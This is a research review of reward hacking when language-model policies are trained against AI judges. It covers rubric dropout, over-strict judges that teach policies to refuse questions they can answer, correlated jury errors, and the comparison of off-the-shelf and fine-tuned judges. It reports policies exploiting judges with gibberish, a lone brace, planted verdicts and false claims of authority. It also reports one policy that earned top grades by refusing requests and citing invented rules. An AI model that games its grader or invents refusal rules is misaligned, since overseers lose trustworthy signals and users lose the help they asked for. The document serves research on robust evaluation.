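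The method works because even the untrained model could follow a rubric it was shown. With the rubric, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel in medicine, about twice the best score that a model trained against GPT-4o-mini reached without seeing the rubric (0.38). But the gap does not measure anything the rubric omits. In training against gpt-oss-120b, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, although the panel preferred the original model to the final medical policy when it judged without the rubric.

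### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout*, by Yang, Guo and colleagues, tries to slow reward hacking rather than detect it. With a fixed rubric, a stock layout that satisfies the criterion "well-organized" earns credit on every question at every step. The method removes a random share of the criteria at each step before computing the reward, so no trick earns credit every time. GRPO compares the answers to a question with each other, so they must all be scored on the same remaining criteria. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

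If a share f of the criteria is dropped, an answer's lead over its group shrinks on average by the factor 1 − f. This happens to every answer equally, so GRPO's normalization cancels it. What remains is noise in the lead, with variance

f(1 − f) × Σ wₖ²δₖ²

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and δₖ is the answer's verdict on it minus the group average. Suppose, for simplicity, that δₖ is 1 wherever an answer is ahead. An answer that leads by 4 points because of one criterion with weight 4 contributes 16 to the sum. An answer with the same lead from four criteria of weight 1 contributes only 4. Dropout therefore makes the reward for a single-criterion trick much less steady than the reward for a broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and not as a proven mechanism.

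Qwen3-8B was trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gold judge, scored its answers on questions and rubrics that were not in training. The table gives the gold scores in percent.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| about 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
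| about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the peaks, but it slowed the decline after them. By step 600 in science, the gold score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none. A method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most was also slightly worse, perhaps because the policy is learning to game those criteria.

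The gains in medicine are small enough to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once, but they ran 50% dropout twice with a 4-billion-parameter policy. One run scored 26.2, 3.0 points above the run without dropout and the largest gain reported in medicine. The other scored 23.1, no better than without dropout. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance.

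Rubrics also contain overlapping criteria. If three criteria are nearly the same, dropping each independently with probability one half removes all three only 12.5% of the time. A variant that drops similar criteria together removes them half the time, and it scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in six comparisons. However, the largest difference relies on the weaker of the two repeated runs, and ordinary dropout scored higher in an earlier pair of runs in the same setting.

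Neither version can add a criterion that is missing from the rubric. Both judges in the study also scored by rubric, so the experiment couldn't measure whether dropout improves answers in ways the rubrics don't cover.

### Twelve verdicts on former capitals

In the runs above, the policy gains from answers that the judge scores too high. Yue and Vance, in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found that a judge can do as much harm by rejecting correct answers. In 814 runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only when the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

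The main judge, Qwen3.5-9B, gave each answer a probability of being correct. With a threshold of 0.5, it accepted so many wrong answers that the policies learned to answer almost every question. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained policy's answers, which for Llama meant a threshold of 0.98. At that threshold, the judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it had given the answer a probability of 0.96.

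Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama already answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After 120 training steps, Llama said "I don't know" to 98% of questions about the 187 other former-state capitals it had known, none of which appeared in training. It still answered 99% of questions about the present-day capitals it knew. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused, so it had not lost the knowledge.

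To test whether those twelve verdicts were the cause, they copied another judge's rejections onto the training questions and changed only the verdicts on the twelve.

| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Former-state capitals refused by Llama | Refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure averages two runs. Yue and Vance repeated the test on Llama with a more lenient grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did. With this grader, rejecting the twelve raised refusals from 5% to 90%.

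Some of the loss under a strict judge comes from strictness alone. When rejections were random but as frequent as the strict judge's, the trained Llama policies refused 50% of questions about the capitals of former states, and the Qwen policies refused 19%. At the lenient setting, Llama refused only 4% to 5% of these questions under random rejections, but 38% and 42% under two of the four judges. It refused 3% and 7% under the other two, so not every judge has this fault at that setting.

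The policies also exaggerated their judges' tendencies. Llama's strict judge rejected answers about the capitals of former states somewhat more often than answers about present-day capitals, and Llama learned to refuse the former-state questions and answer the present-day ones. It refused 62% to 95% of the former-state questions whose answers the judge would have accepted, but answered most of the present-day questions whose answers the judge would have rejected.

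Overall figures don't show this. Per 100 new questions, the policies trained against strict judges refused to answer 25.5 whose answers they knew, compared with 26.6 for policies that were given random rejections and abstained equally often. A developer would have to break refusals down by kind of question to see the difference.

A second category, questions of the form "In what country is X?", had a similar loss. It's unclear how far the effect extends beyond short factual questions. In one attempt with a different refusal task, the judges' rejections didn't cluster in categories, so the researchers couldn't test the effect there.

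### Why a jury has the same fault

Yue and Vance tested an obvious remedy by training policies against the majority vote of five judges. This jury told right answers from wrong ones better than any of its members did. When made as strict as a single judge, it still rejected eleven of Qwen's twelve training answers and ten of Llama's. After training, the Qwen policy refused 85% of the former-state capitals it had known, and the Llama policy refused 95%. A more lenient jury would have rejected only two of Qwen's twelve answers and four of Llama's, but nobody trained a policy against it.

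Voting removes errors only if the judges make different ones. If each pair of judges has errors with correlation ρ, then n judges are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

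Both papers tested juries on fixed answers. Training against a jury probably makes the problem worse. A policy gains little from a mistake that the other judges outvote, so it will learn to exploit the mistakes that most of the judges share.

### Isolated errors and noise

A grader's mistake about a single answer does much less harm on new questions. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a hash function so that the accepted answers had nothing visible in common. By the end of training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the policies' wrong answers to the training questions, because the policies had memorized which wrong answers it accepted. On new questions it accepted 35% to 36%, about the rate expected by chance.

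They put different errors on one scale by dividing the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions.

| Grader's error | Share of the effect that carries over |
|---|---|
| accepts wrong answers chosen by a hash | 0.01 |
| accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
| accepts wrong answers that all the judges accept | 0.26 |
| accepts wrong answers if they are long | 0.67 |
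| rejects right answers to certain types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

The grader's knowledge of individual facts hardly carried over either, adding about one correct answer per hundred new questions. Yue and Vance therefore tried training without a judge. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy and treated an answer as correct if at least 20 agreed on it. If no answer reached 20, only "I don't know" earned a reward. On average, this matched training on the answer key to within 0.2 points out of 100, and the policies refused only 9% to 11% of the former-state capitals. It did worse for Qwen on one dataset, where the model was often confidently wrong, so a developer still needs some labeled questions to set the cutoff.

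Random errors can do little harm even on the training task. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on short programming problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of answers. With 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within one point of the score from training on correct results, and with 30% it was about two points lower. The confidence intervals include somewhat larger losses.

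The arithmetic explains why. Reversing every reward in a group turns its advantages A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

At p = 0.2, the signal the policy gets still points in the right direction on average, at 60% of its correct strength. Reversing the results of individual answers seemed to do more harm, because it scrambles the ranking within a group. Reversing 10% of them lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, though this comes from only two runs.

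But the noise in this experiment was redrawn each time a problem came up, so the policy had no persistent error to exploit. Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled tests don't model a judge's persistent blind spots. They also tried language models as judges, with one run each. The policy's true score peaked at 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2% while the score the judge gave it kept rising.

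### Which errors matter

When a judge's errors are random, one statistic is a good guide to how they affect training. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses J, the share of right answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If J is positive, the errors mostly slow learning. If J is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if J is negative, training makes the policy worse.

J is much less useful for errors with a pattern, because the policy can change J during training. For example, a judge might always be right, except that it accepts any answer containing a certain word. If 1% of the policy's wrong answers contain that word at the start of training, J is a nearly perfect 0.99, but it falls to zero once every answer contains the word.

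*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) ran experiments of this kind on arithmetic problems and concluded that neither J nor the overall error rate predicts the outcome well. Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker wrongly accepted answers with the trigger "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a clean checker. When the trigger was the opening "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy never exploited a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how often the policy produced the trigger at the start and how much reward it gained from it, a combination similar to the exposure measure that Lyu and colleagues used.

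Accuracy still matters as a rough filter. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse, while judges with 92% or more improved it. Among judges that pass such a filter, the errors to look for are those that correlate with something the policy can recognize in a question or reproduce in an answer. Yue and Vance suggest collecting the answers that the untrained model gives consistently, having the judge grade them, and counting the rejections by kind of question. This check needs no training run or answer key. Their judges rejected 75% of the consistent answers about former states, compared with about 40% to 46% of consistent answers overall.

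## Off-the-shelf judges and learned reward models compared

Developers who can train their own scorer have to decide whether it would be harder to exploit than a general-purpose model with a good prompt. There are plausible arguments on both sides. An off-the-shelf judge might be harder to exploit because:

1. It has learned about quality from far more text than any preference dataset contains.
2. It has not absorbed the accidents of such a dataset, for instance that the preferred answers happened to be longer.
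3. It can reason about an answer before grading it, and developers can warn it about known tricks in the prompt.

It might be easier to exploit because:

1. It reads the policy's answer as text, and text can contain instructions.
2. Anyone can study a public model, so people can prepare attacks before training starts.
3. It has had no training for the task and accepts many wrong answers.
4. Nobody corrects its mistakes on the new kinds of answer that the policy learns to write.

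Both arguments tend to exaggerate the difference. A trained judge is an off-the-shelf model with extra training, so it starts with the same general knowledge, reads the same text and can often reason too. The important differences come from what the extra training adds and what it damages. Scalar reward models differ more because they don't write text or follow instructions.

### What fine-tuning adds

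On fixed data, small general-purpose models agree with a gold judge much less than their fine-tuned versions do. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. Qwen3-14B, grading without reasoning, scored 41.7 before fine-tuning and 87.8 after it. Giving the untuned model a rubric that the gold judge had written for the question raised its score to 60.9, which closed about 40% of the gap. The gap was smaller when the judge only had to pick the better of two answers. Qwen3-8B picked the same answer as the gold judge 85.0% of the time when it reasoned, and 94.8% of the time after fine-tuning.

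Raychev and colleagues found a larger gap on short stories, where their gold judge was trained on Reddit votes. Qwen3-4B, reasoning before each verdict, agreed with the gold judge on 60.0% of pairs, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Reinforcement learning on the gold judge's verdicts raised this to 83.2%. Training the same model to imitate the reasoning of the untuned Qwen3-32B raised it only to 64.7%, which suggests that even a much larger general model is poor at predicting these readers' preferences. General knowledge of quality is apparently a poor substitute for preference data when the goal is to predict what a particular audience likes.

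There is therefore good evidence that small untuned judges accept many wrong answers, but the evidence is weaker for large ones. In the *RightDiff* comparison on two standard accuracy tests, the best off-the-shelf judge, a 2024 version of GPT-4o, came within two points of the best trained judge. All the training runs in the next two subsections used off-the-shelf judges with 7 billion parameters or fewer, so they may understate how well a strong general model would do as a judge.

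### Training policies against both

Raychev and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against each of four judges of the same size, two off-the-shelf and two trained, and had the gold judge rate all the policies on one Elo scale. Among judges that answered without reasoning, the trained judge's policy peaked at 961 and the off-the-shelf judge's policy at 476. With that gap, the first policy should win about 94% of comparisons. The trained judge's policy stayed ahead throughout the run.

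Among judges that reasoned first, the trained judge's policy peaked at 803 and the off-the-shelf judge's policy at 542. The trained judge's policy then fell to 501 by step 460, below the other policy's 542. This could mean that the off-the-shelf judge was harder to exploit in a long run, but the evidence is thin. Ten steps earlier, the trained judge's policy was still ahead, 577 to 414. A rating that can rise by 128 points in ten steps is too noisy for a 41-point lead to mean much, and there was only one run per judge. The off-the-shelf judge's policy was also measured only once after its peak at step 460, so nobody knows whether it would have declined too.

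Training the judge let the policy learn more, but it didn't extend how long the policy could safely train against the judge. A low, late peak in the gold judge's score can occur because the training judge is hard to exploit or because it provides little useful training signal. The signal is probably weak when an off-the-shelf judge agrees with the gold judge on 60% of pairs.

Liu and colleagues' one test of an untuned judge fits this reading. They trained policies against the original Qwen3-4B, which reasoned before grading. Its scores for the policies soon rose, but grades from the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, improved only slightly. Policies trained against the fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B ended with high grades from the gold judge. Liu and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from the fine-tuning.

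However, the best-studied of those policies got its high grades by refusing requests and citing invented rules. A policy that doesn't learn to do this gets lower grades from gpt-oss-120b, but its answers may be more useful. We therefore can't tell from the grades which judge produced the better policy.

### When the gold judge also wrote the training labels

Both experiments are biased in favour of the trained judges. Raychev's gold judge labelled the story pairs used to train those judges and then rated the policies, and Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b in both roles. Unlike the off-the-shelf judge, the trained judges were therefore trained on the evaluator's preferences, including its mistakes.

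A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a judge agrees with the gold judge on a share *a* of pairs, and the gold judge agrees with human readers on a share *g*. If the two kinds of disagreement are independent, the judge agrees with the readers on a share

a·g + (1 − a)(1 − g)

of pairs, because two disagreements cancel out when there are only two possible verdicts. Raychev's gold judge matched the readers' votes on 79% of pairs. With *g* = 0.79, the trained judge's 83.2% becomes 69%, and the off-the-shelf judge's 60.0% becomes 56%. The trained judge's lead shrinks from 23 points to about 13.

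It would still be ahead on this estimate, and there is some independent support for that. Raychev and colleagues cite the LitBench paper, which introduced the story collection they used and found that trained scorers, including scalar reward models, predicted readers' votes better than untuned judges did. But the bias could be worse in policy training than on fixed pairs, because a policy moves towards whatever its judge overrates, and a judge trained on the gold judge's labels may overrate the same things as the gold judge. The gold judge would then count some of the exploitation as improvement.

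An answer key avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on either judge's preferences. The studies that come closest to using an answer key suggest the opposite conclusion.

### A verifier that got worse with training

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, to check mathematics answers against a reference. During training, the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned version but not the original. They collected eight solutions to each of 1,000 problems, had GPT-4o label them, and had the small model judge each one eight times. They then fine-tuned the model on about 20,000 of its own judgments that matched GPT-4o's. On the hardest answers to check, the fine-tuned model accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

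They used both versions as judges while training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, on 8,192 answers per step. A program checked each answer first and passed only the ones it rejected to the judge. The judge can then accept correct answers in unusual formats, but it also receives nearly every empty or nonsensical answer.

The table shows accuracy at the best checkpoint of each run. The first two columns show averages over six mathematics tests for policies trained on two different problem sets, and the third shows accuracy on a graduate-level science test. Before training, the policy scored 41.0% in mathematics and 36.4% in science.

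| Source of reward | Mathematics, DeepScaleR | Mathematics, Skywork-OR1 | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program only | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Program and off-the-shelf judge | 57.3% | – | – |
| Program and the same judge, fine-tuned | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |
| Program and General-Verifier (trained) | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |

The reward stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts with the off-the-shelf judge, but with the fine-tuned judge it diverged from them after about 450 steps on DeepScaleR. The policy had learned to answer with a lone opening brace or long stretches of gibberish, and its accuracy collapsed. Results from the best checkpoints don't show this collapse. The same thing happened after about 400 steps on the second problem set and 200 steps in science, where Huang and colleagues didn't test the off-the-shelf judge.

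GPT-4o supplied the fine-tuned judge's labels and also served as the gold judge, so the bias described above should have helped the fine-tuned judge, which makes its failure more convincing. The cause was probably the choice of training examples rather than fine-tuning itself, since General-Verifier is also a trained judge and beat the program alone in all three settings. The fine-tuned judge's training examples were all real attempts at a problem, so it never saw an answer with no content being rejected. Master-RM, whose training data included empty answers, accepts hardly any of them.

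Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison with better controls. A program supplied the gold verdicts, and the policies trained against each judge started from the same weights. The fine-tuned judge was again more accurate on ordinary answers, but it was easier to fool. It accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original model. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

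The fine-tuned judge was exploited in all three of its runs and the original model in one of three, which is weak evidence by itself. If the judges were equally easy to exploit, four exploited runs out of six would include all three of the fine-tuned judge's runs one time in five. The acceptance rates are stronger evidence, since each comes from 471 problems. They also explain the one run in which the original model was exploited, because that was the only one where the starting policy wrote the right strings often enough.

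In both studies, the fine-tuned judge's prompt included the problem, while the original model's prompt contained only the two answers to compare. Leaving out the question can matter a great deal, as Zhao and colleagues found when they removed it from Qwen2.5-72B's prompt. Some of the gap between 63% and 13% may therefore come from the prompt rather than the fine-tuning.

### Differences within each kind

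Huang and colleagues also tested how often judges accept 13 kinds of worthless answer. The table gives the acceptance rates, in percent, of two off-the-shelf and three trained judges for six of these kinds.

| Kind of answer | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (off-the-shelf) | The same, fine-tuned | Qwen2.5-7B (off-the-shelf) | General-Verifier (trained) | xVerify-0.5B (trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
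| False claim of authority | 21.7 | 35.0 | 1.9 | 22.1 | 0.0 |
| Bare claim to be correct | 25.5 | 27.6 | 7.6 | 28.5 | 0.4 |
| Stray symbols | 23.6 | 29.5 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 0.2 |
| Gibberish | 20.8 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 0.2 |
| HTML or Markdown wrapper | 13.6 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 7.2 | 0.0 |
| Planted verdict | 5.3 | 16.1 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.0 |

The differences among off-the-shelf judges and among learned reward models are larger than any consistent difference between the two kinds. Among larger off-the-shelf models, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of worthless answers on average, while Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a version specialized in mathematics, accepted 12.0%. You can predict little about how a judge handles worthless answers from knowing only that a developer fine-tuned it.

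Average acceptance rates can also mislead. Fine-tuning halved the small model's acceptance of gibberish, yet gibberish was one of the two tricks the policy used against it. Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 8.3% of stray symbols on average, but Lyu and colleagues found that it accepted a lone brace on 69% of problems, slightly more often than the fine-tuned judge did.

The trained judge xVerify was the most robust by a wide margin. In Lyu and colleagues' audit, the 0.5-billion-parameter version accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it in six runs. Huang and colleagues trained a policy against the 3-billion-parameter version. The judge's reward stayed within 0.004 of the gold reward, and the policy reached 21.7% on the 2024 AIME problems at step 550 without a late collapse. The policy trained with the off-the-shelf judge peaked at 20.4%.

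Huang and colleagues give two reasons for xVerify's robustness. It outputs its verdict directly, so an answer can't steer it through a written chain of reasoning. Its training also focuses on telling right answers from wrong ones, which may teach it to ignore everything else. They recommend such judges whenever a program alone isn't enough to check answers.

The first reason can't be sufficient, because Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning judges also gave their grades directly, and policies hacked every one of them. Those judges had no reference answer. Comparing a short answer with a short reference answer is a narrow task, and a small model can apparently learn it well enough to leave a policy almost nothing to exploit, but there may be no equally narrow way to judge an essay.

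### Instructions and warnings

Off-the-shelf judges are designed to follow instructions, but instructions planted in an answer don't always work on them. The forged prompt template in Zheng and colleagues' null models worked on GPT-4, but in Huang and colleagues' tests, planted verdicts worked on Qwen2.5-7B only 0.2% of the time and never on Qwen2.5-72B. Fine-tuning the small DeepSeek model tripled the rate at which it accepted planted verdicts, from 5.3% to 16.1%. The roughly 20,000 training examples evidently didn't teach it to treat the answer as data, and they may have weakened whatever earlier training had taught it to do so. The policy that invented rules against writing essays also learned to do so against a trained judge. Of the scorers considered here, only scalar reward models are safe from such instructions.

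Being able to add a warning to the prompt looks like an advantage for an off-the-shelf judge, mainly because editing a prompt takes minutes. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, needed 20 to 30 hours on eight GPUs to teach a judge to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, and then another 20 to 40 hours of reinforcement learning on 32 GPUs.

Warnings often don't work. Liu and colleagues warned gpt-oss-120b about answers crafted to get a high score, but it still gave top marks to the invented rules. Huang and colleagues told off-the-shelf judges to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings. Qwen2.5-7B accepted no gibberish, but the small DeepSeek model accepted 20.8% of it. A warning seems to help only when the model can already recognise the problem. Warnings also aren't an advantage unique to off-the-shelf judges, since Liu's trained judges had the same warning in their prompts, and policies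 exploited them anyway.

Reasoning improved the untuned judges in both studies of open-ended tasks. Raychev's off-the-shelf judge led to a peak of 542 with reasoning and 476 without it, and reasoning raised the untuned Qwen3-8B's accuracy in Liu's pairwise test from 79.8% to 85.0%. But a trained judge can also reason, with mixed results for the policy.

### Attacks prepared in advance

Whether a scorer is public is separate from whether it was trained for scoring. Many trained scorers are public, including xVerify, General-Verifier and the Skywork reward model that Zhang and colleagues fooled with gibberish. Many developers keep their own scorers private, but a private judge fine-tuned from a public model may inherit some of that model's weaknesses. Strings that Li and colleagues discovered on other model families also fooled Omni-Judge, a trained judge.

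A person who submits answers to a public benchmark can spend weeks testing a public judge beforehand, but a policy in training can't. It can benefit from published attacks only if it already tends to write them, perhaps because they were in its training data. The ordinary small policy in Lyu and colleagues' study almost never wrote any of the study's 14 known attack patterns. Larger models that have read more about attacks on judges may write them more often, but nobody has measured this.

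For training, a more relevant risk is that a policy and a judge from the same public model family may share biases, so that the policy already tends to write what the judge overrates. Raychev and colleagues used Qwen3 models for every policy and judge, trained or not, so their experiment can't show whether fine-tuning reduces this risk.

### Scalar reward models and direct RLAIF

All the comparisons so far are between judges that write text. Literature searches found no controlled experiment that trains the same policy against both a scalar reward model and a prompted judge and tracks how far it exploits each. Ackermann and colleagues used both kinds of scorer, but on different tasks. Choi and colleagues applied both to the same summaries but did not train a policy.

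The closest comparison is an older experiment in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), in which Lee and colleagues tested two ways of using a language model's preferences. In the usual method, the language model compares pairs of answers, and developers train a separate reward model on these comparisons. In the method they introduced, direct RLAIF, the language model scores each answer itself during training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that this score, from 1 to 10, is used directly as the reward. Direct RLAIF did better than the usual method. Later work such as *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) uses a similar set-up, in which a language model scores new answers throughout training.

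The survey attributes the advantage partly to the separate reward model becoming stale, since it learned only from the initial policy's answers. A 2026 statistical treatment, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as distribution shift, where accuracy on the old answers does not guarantee accuracy on the new ones. A prompted judge was not fitted to the old answers, though it can still be wrong about the new ones.

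This result is limited evidence about exploitation. The reward model in the experiment was a copy of the judge's preferences, so it had the judge's errors plus its own errors in copying. A reward model trained on human preferences could contain information that the judge lacks, though in the same paper, policies trained on AI preferences and on human preferences did about equally well with human raters. A better policy at the end of training also doesn't show which scorer would resist exploitation for longer under stronger optimization.

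A proper test would have to control for several differences between the two kinds of scorer. The gold measure should be an answer key or human raters, so that neither scorer has learned from it. Both scorers should start from the same pretrained model. Their scores should also be about equally fine-grained; otherwise, the reward model could look easier to exploit only because the policy learned faster from it.

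### How trained judges age

An off-the-shelf judge usually gets no corrections on a policy's new outputs, and a frozen trained judge gets none either. But developers have fitted the trained judge to a particular set of answers, and it may become less accurate as models change.

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with two groups of models. The weaker, mostly older group solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and the stronger group solved 42% to 50%. The researchers fine-tuned three judges of 8 to 24 billion parameters, each in three ways. Each judge saw a correct and an incorrect solution by the same model, and got credit only if it picked the correct one regardless of which was shown first.

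All nine judges trained on the weaker models' solutions were less accurate on the stronger models' solutions, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. This drop comes mostly from the mismatch between training and test data, rather than from good models' mistakes being harder to spot, because judges trained on the stronger models' solutions did better on those than on the weaker models' solutions in eight of nine cases. Training on the stronger models' solutions from the start improved accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

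In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges also did worse on new problems than on new solutions to problems they had trained on, by up to 10.2 points. Some of what a judge learns from fine-tuning is evidently specific to particular questions and helps little once the policy moves on to others.

These losses are small compared with the gains from fine-tuning in Liu's and Raychev's experiments, so an ageing trained judge could still be more accurate than an untuned one. But Singh and colleagues measured accuracy on solutions from other models that had not been optimized against the judge. Training moves a policy toward what its judge rewards, so the judge could lose accuracy much faster.

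Off-the-shelf judges also become outdated, because newer policies may write answers they can't follow. The developer can easily replace one by putting the same prompt into a newer model. A trained judge needs new labels, but it doesn't have to be retrained from scratch. When Singh and colleagues continued to fine-tune three of their older judges on the stronger models' solutions, the drop in accuracy between the two groups shrank from 1.6–5.5 points to 0.4–2.9 points.

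## What changes when the judge or an opponent also learns

During training, developers can also update the judge on the policy's new answers, or keep the judge frozen and train an opponent to point out the policy's mistakes. Researchers in evolutionary computing have studied such arrangements since the early 1990s. They call them coevolution, in which each population's score depends on how it does against the other. They found that an opponent that also learns solves some problems of a fixed test but creates others.

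Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, tried to breed short sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of steps that each compare two items in a list and swap them if they are in the wrong order. The shortest network known at the time for lists of 16 items had 60 comparisons. In each generation, Hillis kept the half of the networks that sorted the most test lists, then recombined and mutated them. After up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 comparisons. Populations got stuck on decent designs that small changes only made worse. The tests also hardly distinguished between networks after the first few generations, because almost every network passed almost every test.

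Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite", a set of 10 to 20 lists, scored a point for every list that the network at the same position failed to sort. When a flawed design became common, tests that exposed the flaw also spread, and the design lost its advantage. The best network evolved this way had 61 comparisons.

A program checked whether each list came out sorted, so a parasite could score only by exposing a real flaw. When a language model picks the winner, a player can also score by misleading it.

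### What goes wrong when both sides move

Later experimenters, including Rosin and Belew, Ficici and Pollack, and Watson and Pollack, studied several recurring problems with coevolution. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) traces them to a single cause: a score measures only how well one side does against its current opponents.

One result is cycling. Cartlidge gives the example of the side-blotched lizard, whose males follow one of three mating strategies, each with its own throat colour. Orange males overpower blue ones, blue males guard their mates against yellow ones, and yellow males mate in secret with the females of orange ones. This is the game of rock-paper-scissors, with these payoffs for the male in each row:

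| | Against orange | Against yellow | Against blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Yellow | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Blue | −1 | +1 | 0 |

When most males are orange, yellow spreads, then blue, then orange again. Each type that spreads does better against the current population, but after three changes the population is back where it started. Biologists saw the shares of the three types oscillate this way over six years.

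Forgetting has the same cause. A skill stops adding to the score once no current opponent tests it. If Hillis's parasites had all switched to lists in reverse order, a sorting network could have lost its ability to sort other lists without its score falling.

In *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, Miconi and Channon evolved two populations of simulated creatures that competed to grab a box, and encountered loss of gradient, or disengagement. One population found a fairly effective method early, and soon all its members could beat every member of the other. The losers then all had the same record, so selection couldn't favour the better ones, and their population drifted at random.

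Overspecialization occurs when one side concentrates on a particular weakness of the other. Cartlidge imagines tennis players whose opponents all react slowly. The players learn to hit harder and harder, neglect accuracy and stamina, and are then badly prepared for an all-round player.

The two sides can also settle into a mediocre stable state, where neither gains by changing its strategy while the other's stays the same. For example, two chess players who always agree to an early draw never lose to each other, but they don't improve either.

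The usual remedy for cycling and forgetting is an archive of past opponents. In Rosin and Belew's "hall of fame", the best individual of each generation joins a permanent list, and new individuals face a sample from this list as well as their current opponents. As the list grows, current opponents count for less, and the contest gradually turns back into a fixed test. Miconi and Channon cite experiments by Nolfi and Floreano in which a hall of fame made individuals better at beating their own ancestors. In the more complex settings, though, those individuals did worse in direct contests with individuals that had evolved without a hall of fame.

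### The same problems with a frozen judge

A frozen judge gives the same text the same score throughout training, apart from random variation, so the policy and the judge can't cycle by adapting to each other. Lyu's policies replaced one exploit with another, but they moved to exploits that the judge accepted more often, and training didn't reward going back. A frozen judge that compares answers in pairs could still make the policy's answers cycle if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Kenton and colleagues didn't examine their pairwise runs in enough detail to show whether this happens.

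A policy can overspecialize even when the judge doesn't learn. A frozen judge has the same weaknesses for the whole run, so the policy can learn to exploit them. Reward hacking is this kind of overspecialization.

The gradient can also vanish without a second learner. If the judge gives all eight answers in a GRPO group the same score, high or low, every advantage is zero, because each score equals the group's mean. If a yes-or-no judge accepts each answer independently with probability q, the share of groups that give no training signal is q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸. That is 0.8% at q = 0.5, 43% at q = 0.9 and 92% at q = 0.99. A policy that has nearly perfected an exploit therefore gets little further signal, including any that might lead it back to honest answers.

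Miconi and Channon fixed disengagement by comparing how well two members of the same population did against the same opponent, using graded scores instead of wins and losses. GRPO already makes this kind of comparison within each group, and averaging several of the judge's votes gives the graded scores.

### Training a critic against the policy

Kenton and colleagues kept their judge frozen but trained the policy against an opponent, a method called debate. One player, Alice, writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and another, Bob, writes a critique of it. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is r, the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. One model plays both roles with different prompts, and about half of each batch trains each role. After training, developers need only Alice's first solution.

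Accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% for Alice alone and 77.3% for training on the answer key. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between Alice alone and answer-key training. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had a higher peak than Alice alone at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The answer-key figure comes from a single run.

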